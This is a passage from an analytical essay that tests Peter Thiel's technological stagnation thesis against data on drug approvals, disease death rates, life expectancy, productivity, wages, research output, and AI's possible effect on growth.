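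Failed drugs add even more to the cost of drug development than paperwork does. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) put the average direct cost of a successful drug at $173 million. Including the drugs that failed raised it to $516 million, and including the cost of tying up the money for years raised it to $879 million. By these figures, two-thirds of direct spending goes on drugs that never reach patients. Thiel's proposal to let people use any safe drug would reduce that waste mainly by allowing companies to sell drugs that would otherwise have failed.

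### New drugs since 2010

Approvals roughly doubled after 2010. The figures below for 2016 to 2025 come from FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 24 Nov.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 | 57 |

FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 approvals as of 9 October. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which tracks the agency's list, showed 57 by 24 November, two short of the 2018 record with five weeks left in the year.

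Scannell's essay describes a break in Eroom's law around 2010 and a modest recovery, while The Century of Biology says that the decline in drugs approved per dollar of research spending has steadily continued. Scannell's account fits the numbers better. At the old rate, drugs per dollar would have fallen by more than two-thirds between 2010 and 2025. Since approvals doubled, a fall that large would have required research spending to grow more than sixfold after inflation, and it grew far less than that. Still, a decade of recovery has reversed very little of the earlier hundredfold decline.

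The recovery also looks smaller when measured by patients instead of approvals. Scannell notes that the number of people eligible for each new drug has fallen, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for such diseases. Genetics helps explain the shift, because a disease caused by one faulty gene is easier to reproduce in the laboratory.

The number of approvals is a poor measure of benefit. Aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that Biogen later withdrew, counted as one new drug in 2021, and a cure for Alzheimer's would have counted the same. According to the FDA, 20 of the drugs approved in 2025 worked in a new way, so more than half were variations on existing treatments. Beate Wieseler and colleagues at Germany's drug assessment institute reported in 2019 that, of 216 new drugs they had compared with standard care, a quarter had a considerable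 or major added benefit and 58 percent had no proven added benefit. Some of that 58 percent may still be better than standard care, because many companies had never tested their drug against it. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* (Manfouo and Seifert, 2025) gives lack of added value as one reason some drugs sell badly.

The count omits vaccines and gene therapies as well, including the Covid-19 vaccines and Casgevy, because it covers only one of the FDA's centres and a different one handles those products. It also excludes new uses for old drugs. Semaglutide was counted in 2017 as a diabetes drug, but its approval for obesity four years later added nothing to the total.

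### Death rates from four diseases

Death rates are closer to what patients care about. The fairest way to use them is to fix a list of diseases and track the death rate for each one, whatever the result. The list should include heart disease, cancer and stroke, which have long been the deadliest diseases in the United States, and Alzheimer's, because Thiel chose it as an example. These four diseases caused just over half of American deaths in 2024.

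The rates below are deaths per 100,000 people a year, adjusted for age. This means statisticians calculate what the rate would be if the population always had the same mix of ages. Without that adjustment, an ageing country would seem to be getting sicker.

| Cause of death | 1950 | 1970 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 589 | 493 | 258 | 158 |
| Stroke | 181 | 148 | 61 | 39 |
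| Cancer | 194 | 199 | 200 | 139 |
| Alzheimer's disease | – | – | 18 | 27 |
| All causes | 1,446 | 1,223 | 869 | 722 |

The earlier figures for heart disease and for all causes are from *Age-adjusted death rates for selected causes of death*, a table by the CDC, the American public health agency. The latest rates are from *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). Because the periods differ in length, the next table gives the changes as an average percentage per decade.

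| Change per decade | 1950–1970 | 1970–2000 | 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | −9% | −19% | −19% |
| Stroke | −10% | −26% | −17% |
| Cancer | +1% | 0% | −14% |
| Alzheimer's disease | – | – | +18% |
| All causes | −8% | −11% | −7% |

Deaths from heart disease fell about twice as fast after 1970 as in the two decades before. At the 1970 rate, heart disease would have killed some 1.4 million more Americans in 2024 than it did. This change is far larger than any in the Alzheimer's trials, and Thiel hardly mentions it in his account of medicine.

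Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that medical treatments explained about 47 percent of the fall in deaths from coronary heart disease between 1980 and 2000, and that lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure, less smoking and more exercise explained about 44 percent. PRB's *U.S. Trends in Heart Disease, Cancer, and Stroke* (2002) also credits better emergency and long-term care, and says diet is unlikely to have helped much, because Americans were getting fatter. Doctors began using angioplasty, clot-dissolving drugs and statins after 1970. But they already had diuretics and beta blockers, so a defender of Thiel could say that some of the later fall in deaths came from wider use of older treatments.

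Alzheimer's is the exception, though much of its apparent rise comes from how doctors and officials record deaths. CDC tables give no rate for it before 2000. Doctors once wrote "senility" or "pneumonia" on many death certificates where they would now write "Alzheimer's disease". In 1999 the United States adopted a new international coding system, which moved deaths attributed to presenile dementia into the Alzheimer's category. Recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose from about 23,000 to about 45,000 in a single year, a jump too large for the spread of the disease to explain. The rate peaked at about 32 in 2020 and has fallen since. The risk of developing dementia at a given age was dropping for much of this time, so the death rate is a bad measure of progress in Alzheimer's research.

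Two decades is a short period for judging a thesis about two centuries, but American death rates go back to 1900. The age-adjusted rate from all causes was then about 2,518 per 100,000 people, though only some states reported deaths. It fell by an average of 9.8 percent per decade from 1900 to 1970. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give a provisional rate of 689 for 2025, the lowest ever recorded. The rate has therefore fallen by an average of 9.9 percent per decade since 1970.

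In percentage terms, the decline in death rates did not slow. In absolute terms it did, from about 185 fewer deaths per 100,000 people each decade in the earlier period to about 97 in the later one. Both calculations are valid, but the percentage seems the better test of medical skill because it measures how much of the remaining danger each generation eliminated, while the absolute figure measures how many lives it saved.

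### The war on cancer

When Thiel complained in 2011 that the war on cancer had not been won, the age-adjusted cancer death rate was 169 per 100,000 people, according to CDC's *Age-adjusted death rates for selected causes of death for all ages*. That was only 15 percent below the 1970 rate, a meagre result for four decades of work. The rate fell by another 18 percent over the next 13 years. When Thiel told the Hoover Institution in 2022 that there had been very little progress against cancer, it was about a third below its 1991 peak.

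Smoking caused much of the rise and fall in cancer deaths. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, so smoking in the 1940s to 1960s kept pushing up cancer deaths until about 1990 and hid any progress doctors were making. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with roughly one in ten now.

In 2024, Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the National Cancer Institute tried to separate the causes. They modelled five common cancers (lung, breast, bowel, prostate and cervical) and estimated that the United States had avoided 5.9 million deaths from them between 1975 and 2020. Less smoking accounted for about 3.4 million of those, screening for 1.4 million and better treatment for 1.2 million, or about a fifth. Treatment accounted for three-quarters of the avoided breast cancer deaths but almost none of the avoided lung cancer deaths.

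That fifth somewhat understates the contribution of treatment, because the five cancers exclude leukaemia, lymphoma and most of the others in which drugs have done best. The effect of treatment is easier to isolate in children, because they do not smoke and doctors do not routinely screen them for cancer. The cancer death rate among American children under 15 has fallen by about 70 percent since 1970, and nearly all of that decline must be due to treatment.

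Survival rates, which charities often quote, are weaker evidence than death rates because earlier diagnosis can raise them even if nobody lives longer. About 49 percent of American cancer patients lived at least five years after diagnosis in the mid-1970s, and about 70 percent do now. But a man who dies of a tumour at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if a scan found it when he was 63, and not if doctors found it when he was 67.

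Thiel is right that cancer has not been defeated. It killed 620,000 Americans in 2024, and some forms remain nearly as deadly as ever. But progress against cancer has been faster since 2000 than at any time in the previous half-century, the opposite of what his thesis predicts. The newest drugs have barely begun to affect death rates. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib for advanced pancreatic cancer. It blocks RAS, a protein that drives most of these tumours and that chemists had failed to block for decades.

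### Life expectancy

Thiel told The Harvard Salient that life expectancy is rising more slowly than it used to. This is true of life expectancy at birth, but not of life expectancy at older ages.

| Years gained per decade, United States | From birth | From age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1970–2000 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2000–2024 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which people would die at current death rates, so early deaths lower it much more than late ones. If ten of 100 babies die at birth and the other 90 live to 70, their average lifespan is 63. If doctors saved five of the ten and those five also lived to 70, the average would rise to 66.5. To get the same gain by treating the old, doctors would have to give each of the 90 survivors almost four more years.

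In 1915 about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1950 clean water, better food, vaccines and antibiotics had cut that to 29, and it is now 5.5. Even if no babies died, life expectancy would rise by only about five months, so nobody can repeat the large gains of the early twentieth century.

Gains in life expectancy at 65 have become slightly larger in each period. Americans of that age could expect to live another 15.2 years in 1970 and another 19.7 in 2024. Someone who thinks the easy work was finished by 1950 could fairly call this increase impressive, though it is small if the only question is how much longer people live.

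In 2011, Thiel cited a slowdown in the growth of American men's life expectancy, which rose by 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 and by 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010. That slowdown occurred entirely within the period he calls stagnant, and both gains were larger than the 1.5 years gained in the two decades before it, from 1950 to 1970.

US life expectancy is an odd measure of medical technology, though. It barely rose between 2010 and 2019, largely because of drug overdoses and a slower decline in heart disease, and then fell sharply during the pandemic. People in Japan and Switzerland get much the same medicines and live to about 84 on average, five years longer than Americans. The American record therefore can't be a failure to invent things, but Thiel could call it a failure of another kind.

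### Blockbusters and the FDA

Thiel suspects that cost keeps the FDA from approving many blockbusters (drugs with very large sales). Half of new approvals are for rare-disease drugs, which fits his suspicion, but the GLP-1 drugs do not fit it.

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It prompts the pancreas to make insulin, slows stomach emptying and reduces appetite. The natural hormone lasts only minutes in the blood, so chemists designed versions that last for days. The FDA approved the first drug of this type in 2005, for diabetes. It approved liraglutide for obesity in 2014, semaglutide in 2021 and tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone, in 2023.

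In a trial of 1,961 adults, those who took semaglutide lost 14.9 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent on placebo. In another, people on the highest dose of tirzepatide lost about 21 percent. A third trial followed 17,604 overweight people with heart disease for more than three years. Of those on semaglutide, 6.5 percent had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 8 percent on placebo, a relative reduction of 20 percent. Doctors would have to treat about 67 such people to prevent one of these events. Nausea is common, and most people regain much of the weight if they stop taking the drug.

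The FDA does not seem to be holding back drugs with very large markets, even for obesity, which affects about 40 percent of American adults. A poll by the health research group KFF in late 2025 found that about one adult in eight was taking a GLP-1 drug. The FDA put orforglipron, a GLP-1 pill, into a new programme for national priorities and approved it in April 2026 after about 50 days, according to Laafon. In the same year it approved new drugs for high blood pressure and high cholesterol, two weekly insulins and a pill to prevent second strokes.

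Thiel's worry about cost is reasonable. If 100 million Americans took a drug that cost $1,000 a month, the bill would be $1.2 trillion a year, more than a fifth of what the country spends on health care. But it was insurers, employers and Congress that refused to cover weight-loss drugs. Congress excluded them from Medicare's drug benefit in 2003. The FDA does not consider price when it decides whether to approve a drug.

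The private investors in whom Thiel places his hopes also mostly missed obesity drugs, the largest commercial opportunity in the industry's history. The Century of Biology says that biotechnology start-ups and their backers overlooked obesity because the big drug companies showed little interest in buying obesity treatments. Two of those companies, Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly, eventually developed the successful drugs themselves.

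The drug industry's finances now depend heavily on this one discovery. *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consultancy Deloitte, puts the return that large companies can expect on their late-stage research at 7 percent in 2025, up from 4.3 percent two years earlier. Without the GLP-1 drugs and their relatives, it would have been 2.9 percent, down from 3.8 percent in 2024, according to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom*. The low return on the rest of the industry's research is only weak support for Thiel, because a few successes have always paid for most drug research, and leaving out the best one will make almost any period look poor.

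### What chemists say to software investors

In *Zero to One*, Thiel described biotechnology start-ups as random in approach and staffed by "high-salaried, unaligned lab drones", and software start-ups as the work of committed hackers. A working chemist who writes the blog Chemjobber (2014) objected that biotechnology start-ups are mostly organised like software ones. Professors may only advise them, but the young scientists who did the laboratory work often join full-time, and their pay depends on results. Medicinal chemists change a promising molecule piece by piece and test what each change does, rather than combining molecules at random.

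Derek Lowe, a chemist who has written the blog *In the Pipeline* since 2002, has a more general answer to technology executives who think drug research should move as fast as computing. In 2007, after Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, complained that medicine lacked the pace of the chip industry, Lowe replied that medical research is harder because engineers designed every part of a chip and can look up how it works, while nobody designed the human body and researchers still don't know what most of its parts do.

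The same reply works against Thiel, who had already partly conceded it. *Zero to One* describes biology as poorly understood and natural, and software as well understood and artificial. If so, that difference can explain why drugs take longer to develop than apps without assuming that scientists are lazy. Lowe's point doesn't rule out bad regulation or timid companies as causes. Biology was also just as complicated in 1950, so its complexity can't explain a decline unless researchers have used up the easier problems, an explanation Thiel finds self-serving.

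### Faster biology and drugs designed with AI

In an essay on biomedical progress, Markov Bio makes a better argument for stagnation in medicine than Thiel usually does. It argues that basic biology has sped up enormously while medicine has not. The price of DNA sequencing, for example, has collapsed. Researchers could measure which genes were active in each of 50,000 worm cells at once in 2017, and in each of four million human cells three years later. The supply of cures has not grown comparably. Scannell observes the same pattern over the longer period since 1950, when the tools of drug research became thousands of times cheaper to use but drugs became more expensive.

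The most likely explanation is that the tools improved steps that were not bottlenecks. Chemists could already make more molecules than anyone could afford to test in people. The tools have helped in choosing what to test: The Century of Biology reports that drugs are two to three times more likely to succeed if human genetics supports their mechanism. Discoveries also take a long time to become treatments. Scientists identified GLP-1 in the 1980s, about 35 years before semaglutide became an obesity drug, so the biology of the 2010s may not affect death rates until the 2040s.

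Artificial intelligence could shorten that delay, or it could be another tool that speeds up a step that isn't causing it. The most advanced test is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within about five years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well.

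Chemists designed Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, using physics simulations and machine learning, and it has already succeeded in phase 3. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends mostly on the definition. Neither drug was among the FDA's 57 approvals by late November.

Evidence that AI is improving drug development across the industry is still thin. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes an early benefit in programmes that use AI. However, success rates across all drug research held steady in 2025, and development took as long as at any time in the past decade. In 2023, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest near-term effect, because its training data come from the same unreliable experiments that mislead human researchers. The models have improved greatly since then, so his forecast may already be too cautious.

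His argument about where the difficulty lies has held up better. A company that designs a molecule in one year instead of four still has to wait for clinical trials. AI would save much more if it could predict which drugs will fail. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Raising that to two in ten would halve the number of drugs companies have to test for each success, and would do more to reverse Eroom's law than faster chemistry would.

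## Productivity, wages and the output of science

Thiel prefers an economic test. He told The Harvard Salient that rapid technological progress should "trickle into productivity gains and income growth, which we have not seen". Figures for the whole economy have the advantage that they don't depend on which examples someone chooses, such as planes, reactors or drugs. They support Thiel better than the medical statistics do, but they also reflect many factors other than technology.

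### Total factor productivity

Output per hour of work rises when someone invents a better machine, but it also rises when an employer buys a second machine of the same kind. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, and economists often use it as a measure of technology. The usual method goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow:

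Productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in labour) − (capital's share of income × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours of work by 1 percent and the stock of buildings and machines by 4 percent. If workers receive two-thirds of income and owners of capital one-third, the extra labour accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the growth and the extra capital for about 1.3. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity. The calculation assumes that firms pay for labour and capital roughly what each adds to output.

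Most modern productivity estimates also adjust labour for education, so that an engineer's hour counts for more than a school-leaver's. When The Harvard Salient asked Thiel why the spread of college education had not produced faster growth, he overlooked this and replied that human capital, meaning people's skills, is "non-measurable", like happiness. Economists routinely measure it, though imperfectly, from years of schooling and the wages associated with them, and productivity growth still slows after they adjust for it.

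Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) gives the longest convenient series for the United States.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | About 0.5% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a somewhat different method, puts growth at a little under 1 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, and at about 1.3 percent in 2024.

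The productivity slowdown is the best evidence for the careful version of Thiel's thesis. It is large, begins at about the right time, and appears in absolute gains as well as percentages. At Gordon's growth rates, a bundle of labour and capital that produced 100 units in 1920 produced about 255 in 1970 and 337 in 2014, so the average gain per decade fell from 31 units to 19.

Thiel contrasts the years since 1970 with the two centuries before, but the figures don't support that contrast. Productivity growth between 1890 and 1920 was about as slow as it has been since 1970, even though those years brought cars, aeroplanes and electric power stations. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that Britain's productivity growth was also well under 1 percent a year during the Industrial Revolution. Such early figures are rough, but they suggest that the half-century from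 1920 to 1970 was the exception, and that growth afterwards returned to something like its older pace.

Thiel could answer that the later figures include computing, which he exempts. The revival between 1994 and 2004 came largely from making and using computers, so the rest of the economy did worse than the table shows. Construction did worst. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson reported in 2023 that output per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Construction is one of the best examples of stagnation in the world of atoms, and it would serve Thiel's argument better than Alzheimer's does.

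### What productivity figures miss

Total factor productivity is what remains of output after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so it reflects regulation, management, recessions and errors in the data as well as technology. If a city makes it harder to build houses, productivity in construction falls even though builders know as much as before.

Changes in what people buy can also slow productivity growth. Suppose productivity grows 3 percent a year in factories and 0.5 percent in services such as teaching and care. In an economy that spends 60 percent of its money on factory goods, productivity growth will average 2 percent. If those goods become so cheap that people spend only 20 percent on them, the average drops to 1 percent, even though neither sector has slowed. Thiel partly recognises this, since he told The Harvard Salient that the work of a waiter or kindergarten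 teacher has hardly changed in 100 years. Economists who have tried to measure the effect usually find it explains only a modest part of the slowdown.

A more popular objection is that measured output leaves out the value of free goods. When drivers replace a $10 printed map with a free app, measured output falls by $10 even if the app is far better. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various digital services for a year. The median answers in 2017 were about $17,500 for search engines and $3,600 for online maps. Answers to hypothetical questions are not very reliable, and these sums seem too large to take literally, but the services clearly have some value.

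Earlier statistics also left out the value of free goods, though. Radio and television were free to anyone with a set, and they reached almost every American home between 1920 and 1970. Free goods could explain the slowdown only if their value grew much faster afterwards. Syverson tested a version of this explanation for the slowdown after 2004, which had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion in yearly output by 2015. Available estimates of what people gained from digital services fell far short of that.

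The omission of health matters more here because much of this argument is about medicine. The American government bought its first Pfizer Covid-19 vaccines for $19.50 a dose, and a dose that saved someone's life added no more to measured output than one that made no difference. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in 2006, based on how much people must be paid to accept small risks of death, that the gains in American life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of average annual output in that period. Productivity figures therefore can't show whether medicine has stagnated. But counting health might not remove the slowdown, because the figures also omit the full value of antibiotics and the large fall in infant deaths before 1950.

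### Wages since 1973

Thiel says that younger Americans expect to do worse than their parents, and that he is inclined to believe them. The best-known evidence for this view is the hourly pay of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about four-fifths of the private workforce. They earned an average of $4.14 an hour in 1973 and about $30 in 2024. Consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold over that period, so real pay was only about 3 percent higher in 2024. It fell until the mid-1990s and then slowly recovered.

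The result depends heavily on the measure of inflation. The consumer price index, used above, is slow to reflect people switching to cheaper goods, and its older figures overstate the rise in housing costs. With the Federal Reserve's preferred price index, the same workers' real pay rose by about a quarter. Neither figure includes employers' spending on health insurance, which has grown much faster than wages. A gain of 25 percent in 51 years is still poor, since American wages grew by more than that in the 15 years before 1973.

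But slow technological progress cannot be the whole explanation, because pay grew more slowly than productivity did. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, calculated that output per hour rose by 62 percent between 1979 and 2020, while typical workers' pay and benefits rose by 17.5 percent. Critics think the group exaggerates the gap by using different price indexes for the two, but few deny that the share going to highly paid workers and owners of capital grew. Trade unions represented about a quarter of American workers in 1973 and represent about a tenth now. Competition from imports also held down factory wages. Computers probably did too, by raising the demand for graduates and replacing some clerical and factory jobs, so some of the slow growth in pay probably came from rapid technological change rather than a lack of it.

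Between 1973 and 2019, the median pay of men who worked full-time barely changed after inflation, while that of women rose by more than a third. Technology alone can't explain this difference, since men and women worked in the same economy with the same machines.

### Children who earn more than their parents

In 2017 Raj Chetty and colleagues published an estimate of the share of American children who grow up to earn more than their parents, based on inflation-adjusted household incomes at about age 30. The share fell from about 92 percent for children born in 1940 to 50 percent for those born in 1984.

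This may be weaker evidence for Thiel than it first appears. Chetty and colleagues also calculated how children born in the early 1980s would have fared under different conditions.

| Conditions for children born in the early 1980s | Share who out-earn their parents |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 50% |
| Faster growth, as for those born in 1940, shared as unequally as now | 62% |
| Actual growth, shared as equally as for those born in 1940 | 80% |

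Restoring the old growth rate would close 12 points of the 42-point gap, while restoring the old distribution of growth would close 30. Most of the decline therefore comes from the change in distribution rather than from slower growth. Smaller households also explain some of it, because people now marry later and fewer 30-year-olds live with a second earner.

Thiel could reply that stagnation itself made the United States less equal. He notes that inequality has risen far more during the slow period than it did between 1945 and 1968, and he expects inheritance to matter more when little new wealth is being created. The timing fits, but productivity also slowed sharply in France and Japan in the 1970s, and inequality rose much less there than in the United States. American policy and institutions must account for a good part of the difference.

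### A hundred times as many PhDs

In his newest argument, Thiel told The Harvard Salient that universities now produce around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s. Even if progress is as fast as it was then, he said, the average scientist must be 99 percent less productive.

The factor of 100 is roughly right for 1920, when American universities awarded about 600 doctorates, compared with about 58,000 in 2023. By 1930 the number had reached 2,300, so today's total is closer to 45 times the average for the decade. Using 45 hardly changes the result, since the fall is still 98 percent. The number of new PhDs is also a poor measure of the number of researchers, since many PhDs never do research. Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin is one of Thiel's two examples from the decade, had a medical degree but no PhD.

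The assumption that progress is equal matters much more. If science now makes ten times as much progress as in the 1920s, the fall per scientist is 90 percent, and if it makes 100 times as much, there is no fall. Thiel gives no measure of scientific progress. He names quantum mechanics and penicillin, but a decade that included quantum mechanics is an unusually demanding standard. Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that the share of Nobel laureates in physics who did their prize-winning work by age 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923. A new theory had made much of what older physicists knew less useful, which does not happen every decade.

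More importantly, the calculation assumes that progress has not slowed, so it can't show a slowdown. Suppose 100 scientists make ten important discoveries a year, and a century later 10,000 scientists make ten a year. Output per scientist has fallen by 99 percent, but the world learns as much each year as before. Nor does the fall mean that scientists have become less able. The best 100 may still make all ten discoveries while the rest do routine work, or each discovery may now need a large team and an expensive machine.

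Thiel is right that this would be worth understanding, because it would mean science had become vastly more expensive. It would also be a warning, since no country can keep multiplying its scientists by 100. He prefers to blame bureaucracy. In 2017 he told Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, that only about 2 percent of its grants went to scientists under 40. The exact share varies with the type of grant, but the average age at which scientists win their first major NIH grant has risen from about 36 in 1980 to over 40. Cautious reviewers may be one reason. Another is that young scientists have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field, an explanation Thiel calls self-serving.

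### Chips, crops and research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did a much more careful version of the same calculation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

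The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but keeping up that rate took about 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning. Research productivity in chips, measured as growth per researcher, therefore fell by 94 percent, or almost 7 percent a year.

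Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in work on crop yields and in medical research, consistent with Eroom's law. They estimated that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and that research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

The case of chips counts against the stagnation thesis, although people often cite this paper in support of it. Computing is the one field that Thiel agrees has advanced very fast, and its research productivity has collapsed. Very fast progress is evidently possible despite such a collapse, as long as somebody pays for enough researchers.

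Using percentages also makes the decline look worse. A 35 percent improvement in 1971 meant adding about 800 transistors to Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, it means adding 35 billion. Measured by transistors added, today's researchers are millions of times more productive. Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to prefer percentages, because steady economic growth means a constant percentage increase. But neither measure shows whether scientists have become lazier or duller.

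### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the originality of research directly. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a new paper cites two older ones. Its score moves towards 1 if later papers cite it without the older two, because it has displaced them, and towards −1 if they cite all three together, because it has built on the older work.

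The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, but Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant. Newspapers reported the decline as a sign that science was running out of big ideas. The average fell partly because many more of the other papers were published. This is the same calculation Thiel makes about PhDs, with total progress holding steady.

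In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues reported a serious fault in the data. If a database has no record of a paper's references, it can't show later papers citing them, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst's team reported that many supposedly disruptive papers were of this kind, usually because their references were missing by mistake, and that such mistakes were more common for older papers.

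A few such errors can produce a large decline. Suppose the true average score stays at 0.02, but 20 percent of old papers and 2 percent of new ones have lost their references. The recorded average then falls from about 0.22 to 0.04, a drop of more than 80 percent.

When Holst and colleagues removed the papers without references, most of the decline disappeared. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a similar problem in the original patent data, which left out citations to patents granted before 1976. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that papers now have longer reference lists, which lowers the score by itself. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains after they correct for missing references. They may well be right, but the remaining decline is much smaller than the one reported in the news and too uncertain to be strong evidence of stagnation.

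### AI as a possible end to stagnation

In June 2025 Thiel told Douthat his working guess was that artificial intelligence was "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late '90s". He was not sure this would be enough to end the stagnation. He thought the internet had added perhaps one percentage point to economic growth each year for 10 or 15 years.

Thiel's guess that the internet added a percentage point a year to growth implies a large effect. By Gordon's figures, annual productivity growth has been about 1.2 points lower since 1970 than in the half-century before, so an extra point a year would nearly restore the old rate while it lasted. Thiel probably overestimated the internet's effect, since total factor productivity grew only about half a point faster in the internet's best decade than in the years before.

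AI's abilities have advanced a great deal since he made the comparison, and it now does some of the work that the internet of the late 1990s only helped mathematicians and programmers share. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic published a five-page paper in December 2026 by its model Claude that settled this decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. In software, the evaluation group METR reported in November that the best public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

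AI has also begun to help with the physical world. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Most of the value of an extra day's warning will never appear in productivity statistics.

Those statistics do not yet show a clear effect from AI. American output per hour grew by 2 to 3 percent in 2025, faster than the 1.5 percent a year typical of 2005 to 2019, but growth was as fast in the late 1990s and faster in the 1960s. One or two good years could also come from a strong economy. The boom in data centres makes the figures harder to interpret, because building one raises total output immediately. The building and its chips then count as capital when total factor productivity is calculated, so they raise it only if they produce more than their cost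 would suggest.

A delay between a new technology and its effect on productivity would be normal. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but the productivity of American factories did not surge until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth revived about eight years later.

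The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do within the decade, about 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. The 4.6 percent figure came from studies of earlier models and already looks much too low. By the same method, and with the same saving, AI would have to take on more than 70 percent of all work to deliver Thiel's extra percentage point a year for a decade. Larger savings or new products would lower that share.

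Thiel was slow to take an interest in AI, and The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) quotes him in its title. In September 2026 he told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation. He still thought progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s, but noted that people were now debating whether AI was moving too fast. The next month he gave closed-door talks in Nashville. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that he presented regulation of AI as a step towards a "one world government". That fear is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is only as significant as the internet.

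AI could matter most for the problem Bloom and colleagues described. If research productivity halves every 13 years, a country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate, and it will eventually run out of people to train. A company can copy a capable AI system as often as its computers allow. Such copies would help least where research has to wait for something physical, such as a patient's response to a drug. An acceleration would therefore probably appear first in software and mathematics, and only later in the fields Thiel calls stagnant.

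## How the choice of examples shapes the verdict

Thiel's critics accuse him of cherry-picking, and he could accuse them of the same. Both sides' examples are mostly true. Concorde stopped flying, for instance, and the mRNA vaccines arrived in under a year. The dispute is over what a handful of true examples can show about half a century of technology.

One real advance refutes the claim that there has been no progress, but even a long list of recent advances can't refute the claim that progress has slowed without a matching list for the earlier period. Suppose medicine made 15 important advances between 1970 and 2020. Progress slowed if there were 25 in the previous fifty years, and sped up if there were ten. A list of stalled fields can't show a slowdown without the same comparison, since plenty of fields may have been stalled in 1950 as well.

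Supporters of the thesis often complain that critics read it as a claim that progress has stopped. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, doubted the thesis until he studied the history and the numbers, and he starts his defence by explaining that stagnation does not mean zero progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Stagnation Is Real* replies to a critic that the thesis "never claimed that wage and productivity growth stopped altogether", only that both broke from their earlier trend.

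### The biotechnology rebuttal and the reply to it

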